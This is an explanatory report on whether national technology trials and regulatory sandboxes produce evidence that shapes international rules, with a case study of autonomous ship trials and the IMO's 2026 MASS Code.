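# Do national pilot regimes produce evidence that later shapes international agreements?

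## What is a national pilot regime, and when has one shaped an agreement?

A national pilot regime is a legal arrangement by which one jurisdiction permits a technology, with limits on time, place or number or under supervision, before general rules for it exist. Governments use pilot regimes when a product does not fit existing law. Traffic codes, for instance, are written for cars with drivers. A government can let a few operators run driverless cars within limits and watch what happens, instead of banning the cars or rewriting the code at once. Many of these technologies also cross borders, so states later meet to write common rules for them. The question is whether what governments learned from their own trials influenced those rules.

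In 2022 the European Union adopted a law with "pilot regime" in its title, for firms that trade and settle securities on distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind blockchains. It exempts approved operators from parts of EU financial law for a limited time. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2020)594* reprints a recital stating that the regime is meant partly to let supervisors draw lessons and gain experience of the risks. The law also requires the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to report on the results and advise whether to extend, amend or end the experiment or make it permanent. The regime had produced little evidence by the time ESMA (2025) reported, with three authorised operators, two of them running, and ESMA called its own observations early and high-level.

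### Forms of pilot regime

The common forms are the exemption, the test area, the conditional approval and the sandbox, and they often overlap.

In an exemption, a regulator lifts a particular rule for a named operator. Attrey, Lesher and Lomax (2020), in *The role of sandboxes in promoting flexibility and innovation*, give an example from the United States. In 2018 the aviation regulator chose ten of 149 applicants to fly drones for 30 months in ways its rules then forbade, such as at night. A test area relaxes the rules inside a boundary, as in the testbeds for driverless cars that South Korea, China and Germany have opened. In a conditional approval, the regulator lets a product on to the market early and asks for the missing evidence afterwards. For example, a medicines agency may allow a company to sell a treatment for a fixed number of years while the company collects results from patients.

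A regulatory sandbox is a pilot regime in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gave the model its distinct form in 2016, according to CIPL's *Designing Effective Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Tests typically last between six months and two years.

Definitions differ on how central a waiver of the rules is to a sandbox. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, treats a temporary waiver as the typical core. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Regulatory Sandboxes and Experimentation Clauses* (2020) require only supervised testing, for a limited time and in a limited part of a sector, with safeguards. In practice, sandboxes are often closer to the looser definition. Attrey and colleagues found that firms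 approaching the sandbox of Britain's energy regulator mostly received advice on existing rules. When they wrote, the regulator had offered a way round a rule in three cases.

The form of a pilot regime affects the kind of evidence it produces. Digital Regulation Platform's *A case for ICT Regulatory Sandbox* (2023) distinguishes a test licence, which tests whether a technology works, from a sandbox, which tests whether a market-ready product fits the regulations. The licence-holder gets measurements, while the sandbox regulator mainly learns which rule stands in the way. The measurements are more useful to someone drafting an international safety limit.

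In principle, a sandbox should end in a document that others can use. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), the OECD asks regulators to write a final evaluation that covers whether they collected the right data, which of the expected risks materialised, whether the results are robust enough to support the next step, and what changes to the regulations would follow. But it also notes that regulators and firms normally draw up their testing plans in strict confidence, and that sandboxes rarely lead to immediate new regulation, with most changes coming in guidance and advice. So even within one country, the link between a trial and new rules is loose. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, goes further and argues that the cost of sandboxes is justified only where governments take the aim of effective regulation seriously, since it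 is easy to run them as a quicker way to market.

### How states write a common rule

Most technical rules that apply across borders come from standing international bodies. Typical examples are the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. Their procedures differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

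A state begins by submitting a paper. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), governments discuss new developments in six main bodies and can raise the need for a new treaty or an amendment in any of them, according to IMO's *Conventions*. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a state, a committee member or an international organisation can put a proposal to the governing Council, a committee or an expert panel, according to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority. If that body agrees, the proposal goes on for technical examination, usually by the nineteen specialists of the Air Navigation Commission.

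A working group or panel then drafts the text. In aviation, the draft goes back to the commission for a preliminary review, and ICAO sends it to all member states for comment. The commission considers those comments in its final review, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation.

A committee or council adopts the result. At ICAO, this is the Council, which has 36 of the 193 member states. ICAO says that adoption usually takes about two years from the first proposal, and it maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices this way.

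States then apply the rule through their own laws and inspectors. Neither agency has a police force, and the IMO has no power to enforce its treaties. The country whose flag a ship flies carries most of the responsibility for enforcement, although a port can detain a ship that is plainly unsafe.

Under this procedure, a government with trial results can include them in the paper that starts the work, submit them as comments on the draft, or send the engineers who ran the trial to the working group. After adoption, it has little chance to use the results until someone proposes an amendment.

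### Treaties, annexes, codes and standards

Here, "international agreement" means any rule text that several states adopt together. Some of these texts are much more binding than others.

A treaty, also called a convention, binds a state that has formally consented to it, usually by ratifying it after signature. A text adopted at a conference has no legal force until enough governments have accepted it, which can take years.

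A binding annex is the technical part of a treaty, which states can amend without renegotiating the whole treaty. The IMO's main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), shows why such annexes exist. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the annexes counts as accepted after two years, or as little as one if the safety committee so decides, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. With this procedure, called tacit acceptance, amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

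A voluntary code is a detailed set of rules that states recommend to one another, and each government may follow, adapt or ignore it. The IMO's founding treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1948), allows the agency to make recommendations as well as arrange the drafting of conventions. The IMO's 2026 safety code for autonomous cargo ships is voluntary.

A standard is a specification or principle that regulators or experts from several countries agree on, and that gains legal force when each country writes it into its own law. One example is the capital rules that bank supervisors agree on at the Basel Committee. ICAO also uses the word "standards" for rules in the annexes to its treaty, but those belong with the binding annexes, because a state must comply with them or notify ICAO of the difference.

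These distinctions affect how much a change of text proves. A government that doubts a trial's results may still let them into a voluntary code, because it can ignore the code. The same wording gets into a binding annex only if that government is persuaded, outvoted or without enough allies to block it. An amendment that passes by tacit acceptance is therefore somewhat better evidence that the case for it convinced governments, though silence may also mean that few of them were paying attention.

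### Four routes into the text

A national regime can leave its mark on an international rule without anyone abroad reading its results.

A trial shapes an international rule through the evidence route when its measured results affect what the drafters write. For example, a country might measure how quickly a remote operator can stop a vehicle, and the working group might then use that result to set the minimum reaction time.

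In the text route, drafters copy or adapt a country's rules, whether or not the country has results to support them. They do this because a working group with a deadline needs wording, and a country that legislated early already has some.

A trial can shape an agreement through expertise when the officials and engineers who ran it go on to draft the international rule. The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* describes governments adding specialists from the civil service and the shipping industry to their delegations as subjects come up. In aviation, ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* explains that commissioners are supposed to act independently of the states that nominate them. Their national experience can still influence them, since a commissioner can set aside a government's instructions more easily than twenty years of experience in its system.

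A country that takes the leverage route prevails because of its market size, its legal claims or arrangements already in place, whatever its trial showed. If most of the world's manufacturers already build to one country's rule, other governments may find it easier to accept that rule than to argue.

A single submission can influence an agreement in more than one way. A state will often attach a proposed text to its results and send the official who wrote both to present them.

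### Four tests of influence

To claim that evidence from a pilot regime shaped an agreement, four things have to hold. Each should leave a trace in the records.

| Test | Document that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The trial came first | The dated permit or order that opened the trial, set beside the first draft of the international provision |
| Its results were submitted | A meeting paper from the state that contains the results, or a formal comment on the draft that does |
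| The international body used them | Minutes, a working-group report or an explanatory note that discusses the results in deciding a point |
| A provision differs because of them | Successive drafts in which a provision changes after the results arrive, with a record that gives the results as the reason |

A trial that began before states adopted the agreement may still have begun after the drafters settled the provision in question, and the date that counts is when they settled it. Committees also "note" many papers, which means only that they acknowledge them. A paper has been used only if someone relied on it, or at least argued about it.

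The last test is the hardest because it depends on what the text would have said without the trial, and nobody can rerun the negotiation to find out. Several countries may have run similar trials, any of which would have been enough. Experts may have already held the same view and cited the results because they were convenient. Sometimes the results support a provision already in the draft, which an opponent might otherwise have had struck out. The text then does not change, so only a record of the defeated proposal to remove the provision would show the trial's effect.

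The case that a trial shaped an agreement is strong if a figure in the draft changes soon after the trial's results come out, the minutes give the trial as the reason, and no delegation had asked for the change before. It is weak if the final wording only resembles the national rule. Influence can also go unrecorded, since a delegate may change position after visiting a test site and never write down why. Missing documents therefore leave influence unproven but don't rule it out.

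A country can submit a trial's results to an international committee without changing the agreement, as an invented case illustrates. Suppose Norland lets 40 delivery robots use the pavements of two towns for eighteen months, at up to 10 kilometres an hour. They make 60,000 trips and seriously injure nobody, though how much that record proves to other countries is a separate statistical question. A year after the trial starts, an international road-safety committee begins work on a voluntary code for these robots. Its working group needs a speed limit and takes 6 kilometres an hour from older rules on powered wheelchairs. Norland submits its results in a twelve-page paper. The group notes the paper and moves on to lighting, and the committee adopts the code with the limit at 6 kilometres an hour.

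Norland's trial passes the first two tests because it came first and Norland submitted the results. It fails the others because nobody used the results and the group would have chosen the same limit anyway. Norland's transport minister can still truthfully announce that the country contributed its experience to the new code. Such statements are common, but they establish only that a country submitted its results.

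Suppose instead that, before adoption, a much larger country whose companies make most of the world's delivery robots refuses to accept any limit below 10, and the committee gives way. The final code matches Norland's rule exactly, so anyone who compared the two texts would credit the trial. They would be wrong, because the larger country decided the matter through its market, which is influence by leverage.

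Only influence through evidence counts towards a yes, because the question is about evidence. Influence through a national regime's wording, people or weight in the market is also real, but it is counted separately.

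## What can a trial in one country prove to the others?

A trial can influence an agreement through evidence only if officials in other countries believe the results and expect them to hold in their own countries. Both conditions depend on factors that can be partly calculated. Economists have also modelled an earlier problem, which is that a government may have little reason to run a trial that other countries could use.

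### How far a good report should change minds

Suppose a country reports that a new technology did well in its trial. Before the report, officials abroad thought the technology was as likely to be safe enough as not. They also think such a trial produces a good report 90% of the time when the technology is safe enough and 30% of the time when it isn't, because short trials can miss problems.

Imagine 200 such technologies, half of them safe. The officials would receive 90 good reports about safe technologies and 30 about unsafe ones. Of those 120 good reports, 90 are right, so a good report should raise their belief from 50% to 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

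0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the reporting government wants to attract the industry. It may choose the easiest routes or stop the trial before winter, and so report good results for 70% of unsafe technologies. The officials would then receive 90 good reports about safe technologies and 70 about unsafe ones, so a good report should raise their belief only to about 56%. They would need five independent good reports from governments like this one to be more confident than a single good report from the more careful government would make them.

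A government that wants other countries to trust its trial results can therefore gain a lot by making it less likely that an unsafe technology gets a good report. For example, it could publish the plan before the trial starts or give outside investigators the raw data. If these steps cut the chance of a good report on an unsafe technology from 30% to 10%, other countries' confidence that a technology with a good report is safe would rise to 90%.

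Officials' initial confidence also matters. An official who was 10% confident should be only 25% confident after reading the careful government's report, while one who was 80% confident should rise to 92%. Two delegations can therefore read the same report correctly and still vote on opposite sides.

Politics also affects what officials take from a result. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, by Volden, Butler and colleagues, reports survey experiments in which officials who opposed a policy were less willing to learn from other places' experience of it. According to McCann's *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (2014), Gilardi (2010) found that right-wing governments copied other countries' cuts to unemployment benefits whatever happened to unemployment there, while left-wing governments copied them only where unemployment had improved.

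### What a clean record proves about rare accidents

Governments often report that nobody was hurt in a trial. How much this proves depends on the number of trips. If each trip carries a risk p of an accident, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the risk. If the true risk were higher, fewer than one trial in twenty would end without an accident.

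If an autonomous ferry completes 500 voyages without an accident, the upper bound on its accident rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about one voyage in 167. A fleet making 100,000 voyages a year at that rate would have about 600 accidents a year. In Norland, the invented country, delivery robots made 60,000 trips without seriously injuring anyone. That record is stronger, but it still does not rule out one serious injury in every 20,000 trips.

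Road deaths are so rare per mile that a trial must cover a very long distance to compare the death rates of autonomous cars and human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. No company was known to have a fleet that large at the time. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

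The 275 million miles is a minimum, since it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for cars that do sometimes fail, and for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
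| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The smaller the difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers, the harder it is to detect. Showing that the cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, rather than 20% fewer, would take 215 billion miles of driving.

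Short trials are still useful because they measure common events well. If the ferry loses contact with its control room on 40 of its 500 voyages, the true rate is probably between 6% and 11%, which is precise enough for a committee writing a rule on lost contact. Trials also uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. For rare harms, Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, but they expect uncertainty to remain.

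Countries could also combine their records. Six countries with 500 accident-free voyages each have 3,000 between them, which lowers the upper bound to one accident in 1,000 voyages. But they can add the voyages together only if they count accidents in the same way and test very similar ships in very similar conditions.

### Whether the results hold elsewhere

The calculation for road deaths has the same limitation. It assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the systems engineer Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update can break that assumption within a single country, and moving the system to another country nearly always breaks it.

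A trial's results may not apply in countries where conditions differ. Testing a remote-controlled ferry in a fjord, with sheltered water, a short route and few other ships, shows little about how the system would cope in a crowded strait, where dozens of ships may need to give way to one another at once. Drone trials often take place over thinly populated land, but the danger from a falling drone depends mostly on how many people are underneath. In medicine, the patients may differ. Many gene therapies use a harmless virus to enter the body, and patients who already have antibodies to that virus may not benefit. The share of people with those antibodies varies between populations, and hospitals vary in their ability to follow patients for years after treatment.

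The benchmark can also differ between countries. In a country with half America's road death rate per mile, autonomous cars would need to drive twice as many miles without a death, about 550 million, to show that they match its drivers.

A favorable report has much less effect on officials who doubt that its results apply to their own country. Suppose they think that a technology has an 80% chance of being safe in their country if it is safe in the trial country, and a 20% chance if it is unsafe there. The careful government's report, which raised their belief that the technology is safe in the trial country from 50% to 75%, raises their belief that it is safe in their own country from 50% to only 65%. The promoter's report raises the latter belief from 50% to about 54%, which would change few votes.

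Some trial results apply abroad more readily than others. The time a remote operator takes to notice an alarm will probably be similar in another country with similar training and screens. Accident rates apply less well, because they depend on traffic, weather and what people nearby do. Failures may also apply more widely than successes. If a car's software hands control back to the driver too late, it will probably do so on foreign roads as well, whereas a clean safety record may be partly due to quiet roads.

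Governments seem to pay attention to each other's failures. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* reports the political scientist Craig Volden's finding that American states were much more likely to abandon a policy if similar programmes had failed in other states. But this held only for states with highly professional legislatures. If the same is true of countries, governments with few specialist staff will learn less from a neighbour's trial, however well the neighbour reports it.

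### Learning from others, or reaching the same answer alone

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows why a dozen countries, and then an international body, might adopt similar rules after one country's trial without having learned from it.

Their model has two periods. Governments choose between policies whose political leaning is known, but nobody knows how well a policy works until someone tries it. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other, governments also learn from one another. Both versions produce many of the same patterns. As McCann explains, leaders and laggards appear even when governments don't watch one another, because some have stronger reasons to act early. Adoptions can also cluster among similar or neighbouring governments, and the total can rise along the familiar S-shaped curve,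 because those governments face the same pressures at about the same time. If cheap drones reach every country's shops in the same two years, many aviation regulators will restrict flights near airports without reading each other's reports.

Adam (2015), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, used a computer simulation to test the warning that researchers can mistake clusters of independent decisions for learning. He put 49 simulated states on a seven-by-seven grid, each starting with the worse of two policies and free to switch over ten rounds. In one scenario the states compared only their own results, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours'. The results supported the warning. He suggests that a better sign of learning is governments reversing their own policies while the same people stay in power. McCann draws a similar test from the 2008 model: if similar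 governments drop a policy, and their decisions do not simply bunch together in time, they have probably learned from each other's experience.

The main objection, which Gilardi suggests, is that this is too pessimistic about what researchers can find out. International agreements are in some ways easier to study than the American state laws that much of this research has used, because committees leave meeting papers and successive drafts. Someone applying the four tests of influence can look for the trial's results in those documents instead of inferring learning from dates of adoption.

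### Why governments may run trials that others cannot use

A government that can watch its neighbours' experiments has less reason to run its own, a problem economists call free-riding. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013 working paper, final version 2015), Callander and Harstad concluded that separate governments also tend to choose experiments that are too different to be useful to one another.

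One model has two jurisdictions, which can be provinces or independent countries. Each picks a policy design and then decides whether to pay for an experiment that might make it work better. After seeing both results, each adopts one of the two designs. Each also has a favourite design and, among designs that work equally well, prefers those closer to that favourite.

In one of their numerical examples, a successful experiment is worth 1, it succeeds one time in three, and it costs 0.25. A country on its own would run it, because the expected gain of 0.33 is more than the cost. If its neighbour is already testing the same design, the country's own experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The expected gain is then 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the country would rather wait and copy.

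A country can discourage its neighbour from copying its trial instead of running one by testing something the neighbour would not want to copy. Suppose the two countries' favourite designs are 0.4 apart on a scale where the loss from a mismatch is the square of the distance. The best experiments for the two countries together would be 0.22 apart, with each testing something a little closer to the other's taste. By the paper's formulas, the designs they actually test are 0.625 apart, which is further than either country would like. Each makes its own trial worse to push the other into running one. If the favourites are less than 0.24 apart, the loss from doing this is too large and only one country experiments. If they are at least 0.5 apart, both countries test their favourites.

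A real government might get the same result without any such calculation, by ignoring its neighbours. As Callander told Andrews (2015), in an article for Stanford's business school, "I choose a policy that fits me perfectly". For example, a country might build its drone trial around a traffic-control system that no other country has. Its results would then be of little help to a committee writing rules for every country.

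Callander and Harstad found that a later common rule can improve matters. If governments know that a central authority will eventually impose one design on all of them, each has a reason to make its own design successful and acceptable to others, so that it can avoid having to adopt someone else's. This would be an argument for announcing an international agreement before the trials start. But a common rule helps only under some conditions. With two jurisdictions, an experiment must be more likely to fail than to succeed. With more, leaving the decision to each jurisdiction is always better once their number reaches one divided by the chance of success. At a success rate of one in three, three countries are already too many, and the International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 members. The model also assumes that no jurisdiction can leave, while a state can often decline to apply an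 international rule.

For new technologies, the weakest assumption is that a government does not care whether others copy it. A country that makes autonomous ships gains when foreign ports accept them, so it has a reason to run trials that foreigners will find convincing. Callander and Harstad allow for this in an extension of their model, where each side gains if both end up with the same policy. Jurisdictions with very different preferences may then choose more similar experiments, even without a central authority. But the same commercial interest also tempts a government to behave like the promoter in the first calculation, so its results may be relevant to other countries but hard for them to trust.

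There is also evidence that countries do not always free-ride. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries' climate measures tend to rise together over time, although each country could leave the cost to others. He attributes this to countries learning from one another's measures whether such policies work and are worth the cost.

### Common goals, local trials and peer review

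If countries left to themselves produce trials that are hard to compare, one answer is to organise the comparison in advance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) call this approach "experimentalist governance" and define it as a cycle. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake, provisionally agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals however they like. In return, they report regularly and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others who tried different methods. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and procedures based on the review.

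The case for a trial is strongest when nobody knows enough to write a detailed rule. Sabel and Zeitlin argue in *Experimentalist governance* that people often cannot settle precise goals and methods beforehand and have to discover them while working on the problem. Kalra and Paddock propose a similar approach for autonomous cars within one country, in which regulations generate evidence through pilot studies, safety boards review it on a schedule, and requirements change as a result.

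Using the method across borders would help with several of the difficulties above. Common measures would let countries pool their clean records, and reviewers who see the trial plan and the data can make a falsely favorable report less likely. Comparing results from different local conditions would show officials which results depend on those conditions.

National sandboxes mostly lack this structure. According to a VoxEU column, countries approach them quite differently, the programmes are small and scale badly, and rigorous evaluations across countries and sectors are sparse.

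The main objection concerns unequal power. Peer review works if governments report their failures, and a government with a large industry to protect may prefer not to. Reviewers from smaller countries have few ways to punish a thin report, and a powerful state can ignore an unwelcome review. Fossum, in a critical response to Sabel and Zeitlin's work on the European Union, questions the method's assumptions about why participants behave as they do, and how it relates to government by hierarchy. The objection matters more outside the EU, which has courts and a budget to back its requests. Sabel and Zeitlin recognise the problem and argue that experimentalist reforms have their own way of overcoming it.

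Critics also commonly charge that the method hands decisions to technocrats. *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights*, published by the European Society of International Law, replies that it need not do so if the process is open enough for people to challenge and change the results. It also lists a shared perception of a common problem as the first requirement. Countries therefore need some agreement before the cycle can start, at least on what they are trying to prevent and how to measure it. A government that regards a technology mainly as an export and one that regards it mainly as a hazard may not reach that agreement.

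### Communities of experts

In most committees, specialists read the trial results on behalf of everyone else. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of their influence. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals, often in many countries, who have recognised expertise in a field and share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as valid evidence and what policy should achieve. When governments are uncertain, they turn to these specialists for advice, which can bring the governments' positions closer together.

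Haas's best-known case was the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which he had studied earlier. He argued that the international programme strengthened a group of scientists and officials, who then persuaded their own governments to adopt new aims and pressed for stronger and broader rules.

Trials benefit in some ways when specialists agree on what a valid test looks like. These specialists can tell a careful report from a promotional one faster than diplomats can, and they can judge whether a result from a fjord applies to a strait. They also share results informally between countries.

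One objection is that agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments choose their advisers, so they may pick people who already support their plans. Experts with the same training may also miss the same problems. If the engineers who designed a trial also review its results and draft the international rule, ten delegations may be relying on a single judgement about whether 500 voyages without incident were enough.

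## Did autonomous ship trials shape the international shipping code?

In May 2026 the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), a voluntary code for cargo ships that run by remote control or steer themselves. By then several governments had run trials and reported them to the IMO, and one of them, Japan, had led the drafting of the navigation chapter. There is fairly good evidence that the trials influenced the Code through the expertise gained from them, but none of the records connects a provision to a measured result.

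IMO's announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), calls the text the culmination of nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and "on-the-water trials". It does not say what the trials contributed, so it is weak evidence that they shaped the Code.

### How the Code came about

In 2016 Norway's maritime authorities opened a test area for autonomous ships in the Trondheim fjord. The IMO took up the subject two years later, and between 2018 and 2021 its Maritime Safety Committee checked how its existing treaties would apply to ships with varying degrees of automation and where they left gaps. The committee gave high priority to six treaties, according to Hiroyuki Yamada's *IMO MASS Code and its workplan* (2026), a talk by a former director of the IMO's Marine Safety Division. They include the safety treaty SOLAS, the 1972 collision regulations and the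 STCW convention, which sets standards for training seafarers and keeping watch.

This review was a legal exercise. Reading a rule is enough to show whether it assumes an officer on the bridge, so the committee could work out which subjects a new code had to cover without any trial results.

In June 2019, partway through the review, the committee approved interim guidelines for trials. Finland, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the shipowners' association BIMCO had proposed a text, according to the *MSC 101 Report* by IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations. Norway had had a test area for about three years when it helped propose the text. Its expertise seems to have given it influence, though the guidelines are modest and contain no measurements.

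The committee began drafting the Code in 2022 and meant to finish by 2024, but revised the schedule in 2024. It adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July.

### What governments reported

The IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019) were its chance to get comparable results from every trial. They define a trial as one or more experiments, over a limited period, to evaluate other ways of performing a function or satisfying a rule. The country whose flag the ship flies authorises the trial, and coastal and port authorities may also have to agree. A trial must be at least as safe as the existing rules require.

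Paragraph 2.8.3 only encourages authorities "to report the results and lessons learned from trials" to the IMO "through appropriate means", so a government can choose not to report a trial that went badly. The paragraph sets no deadline or format for reports and does not list what to measure.

China, Japan, Norway and Russia sent the IMO accounts of their autonomous ships. Others among its 176 member states may have done so in papers that are harder to trace. *Non-Mandatory MASS Code Development*, a presentation by the IMO official Batista on the committee's 2024 session, lists Norway, South Korea, Japan and China as countries that had already run successful trials. But South Korea's papers to the 2026 session dealt with other matters, such as artificial intelligence for maintenance on board.

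China's account came closest to what the guidelines encouraged. According to the *Report on MASS trials in China* by the country's Maritime Safety Administration, China tested the guidelines on two ships. One was a 110-metre container ship, built in 2021, that can sail with its crew in control, by remote control or autonomously. The other was a 50-metre test vessel that people on shore steered when it berthed or entered heavy traffic. China's report to the IMO made recommendations on risk assessment, crew qualifications, communications, information sharing and liability. The administration presents this as practical evidence for improving the guidelines. But in autumn 2025, an IMO working group decided that a proposal to review the guidelines was outside its remit.

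In 2024 Norway submitted "Ongoing MASS projects in Norway", which appears in the Norwegian Maritime Authority's report on the MSC 108 session, *Delegasjonsrapport MSC 108*. It was an INF paper, the IMO's label for papers that offer information and ask for no decision. In 2026 Russia reported on the general outcomes of using autonomous ships under its flag. The four governments did not follow a common format, so nobody could combine their records.

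The clearest evidence of how the committee treated such accounts is its handling of papers in May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* lists the documents that the working group was to use in finalising the Code. Most of them concerned wording, consistency and the forms of certificates. The committee put Russia's account of its ships, and a Japanese paper on its latest trials, on a separate list for planning the later period of trial use. The working group ran out of time before it reached that subject. Another Russian paper, which proposed clearer wording for the Code, did go to the drafters.

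### From six Japanese ships to a chapter of the Code

Japan's trials are the easiest to trace to the text of the code. In February 2020 the Nippon Foundation, a private foundation, launched MEGURI 2040, a programme to develop autonomous ships in response to Japan's shortage of seafarers. Between January and March 2022 the programme demonstrated autonomous navigation with six vessels, including in crowded Tokyo Bay and on a voyage of more than twelve hours.

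ClassNK, Japan's classification society, sets technical rules for ships and inspects them. Its *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) describes the trials in more detail. Five consortia used a tourist boat, coastal container ships and large ferries on commercial routes. The ships sailed from berth to berth and automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats, while seafarers on board supervised them throughout.

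Later in 2022, Japan's transport ministry shared data from the tests with other countries at a session of the Maritime Safety Committee, according to The Nippon Foundation. Japan also submitted a paper to the working group drafting the Code and led work on the navigation chapter. At the committee's 109th session, the foundation presented the programme to about 250 delegates at lunchtime.

The foundation paid for the programme and has a reason to present it as influential. But Faivre's *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (2026) also lists Japan as leading on navigation, in a table of the volunteers for each chapter.

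Leading a chapter gives a country influence over its structure and first wording, but not control, since at least fifteen states volunteered for the navigation chapter. A country did not need a successful trial to lead. Germany led the chapter on managing safe operations, and Australia and Canada shared the one on maintenance, but the IMO official's presentation does not list any of the three among the countries with successful trials.

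The Code, which IMO published as an annex to the May report, has a "goal-based" navigation chapter. The chapter starts with the goal of providing for safe navigation, then sets functional requirements and the performance expected for each. It divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship has to meet the requirements only for tasks that are automated or controlled remotely. Its navigation system must follow the existing collision regulations, and people must be able to override it immediately.

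Tomoaki Yamada's *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (2026) shows that ClassNK used much the same division when it inspected the MEGURI ships. The influence between the ships and the chapter could have run in either direction, or both, because Yamada gave the presentation a month after the IMO adopted the Code and ClassNK aims to keep its guidelines consistent with international conventions.

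There are clear signs that the IMO influenced Japan. During the project's safety assessment, engineers drafted a procedure for testing automatic docking and left its definitions open until the IMO settled them. But Japan had a binding domestic standard for autonomous navigation from 1 June 2025, according to Midorikawa's *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2026), so it could have offered its own wording almost a year before the IMO adopted the Code.

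The trials' measurements are easier to find in Japan's own rules and inspections than in the Code. ClassNK tests navigation software in simulated encounters, some of them based on records of real traffic. It measures how closely ships pass and how fast the bearing between them changes, and experienced captains judge the manoeuvres. The Code's navigation chapter specifies no passing distance and requires only that decisions to change course or speed be "timely" and within safe operating limits. Drafters could have written this wording with or without seeing the Japanese data.

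Some of the Japanese evidence also concerns ships the Code does not cover. The Code applies to cargo ships, but MEGURI's first tests included a tourist boat and large ferries. A second stage, with four vessels and two remote operation centres, will provide more relevant evidence. Japan reported on this stage to the session that adopted the Code, too late to affect the text.

### Norway's *Yara Birkeland*

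The best-known autonomous ship is the Norwegian *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered vessel that carries about 120 containers at a time for the fertiliser company Yara, on a short coastal route from its factory in southern Norway. The technology company Kongsberg equipped it to follow its route, detect other vessels and dock automatically. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board to supervise the systems, and the owners planned to move control ashore in stages.

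This is a useful trial of equipment in sheltered water, but because the crew can intervene, it is hard to tell how the ship would have performed alone.

Norway's 2024 paper gave the IMO an overview of Norwegian projects. In 2026, Norway and others gave the committee sensible advice on how to organise the trial use of the Code. They drew on experience with other IMO rules and did not report what Norwegian ships had done.

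Against the four tests of influence, the national trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Came first? | Results submitted? | Used by the IMO? | Provision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's six-ship demonstrations, 2022 | Yes, before the navigation chapter took its final form | Yes, data in 2022 | Not shown, though Japan led the chapter | Not shown |
| China's two ships | Yes | Yes, with recommendations on the trial guidelines | Not shown | Not shown |
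| Norway's test area and ships | Yes | An information paper in 2024 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Russia's ships | Unclear | In 2026, to the session that adopted the Code | No, the committee kept the paper for later | No |

Although no influence has been shown, the trials could have shaped the code in ways nobody wrote down. A Japanese engineer who had watched the ferries avoid fishing boats, for example, would have brought that knowledge to every drafting session. This kind of influence through expertise probably happened.

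### A code for ships that hardly exist yet

The main evidence that trials did not play a larger role is how little experience there was with autonomous ships. In June 2026 Hiroyuki Yamada told a seminar of the MEGURI programme that there had been few ships to which the Code could apply. He said the committee adopted it anyway, although it might not be perfect, so that it could mature in use. The IMO also acknowledged in its announcement that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is limited.

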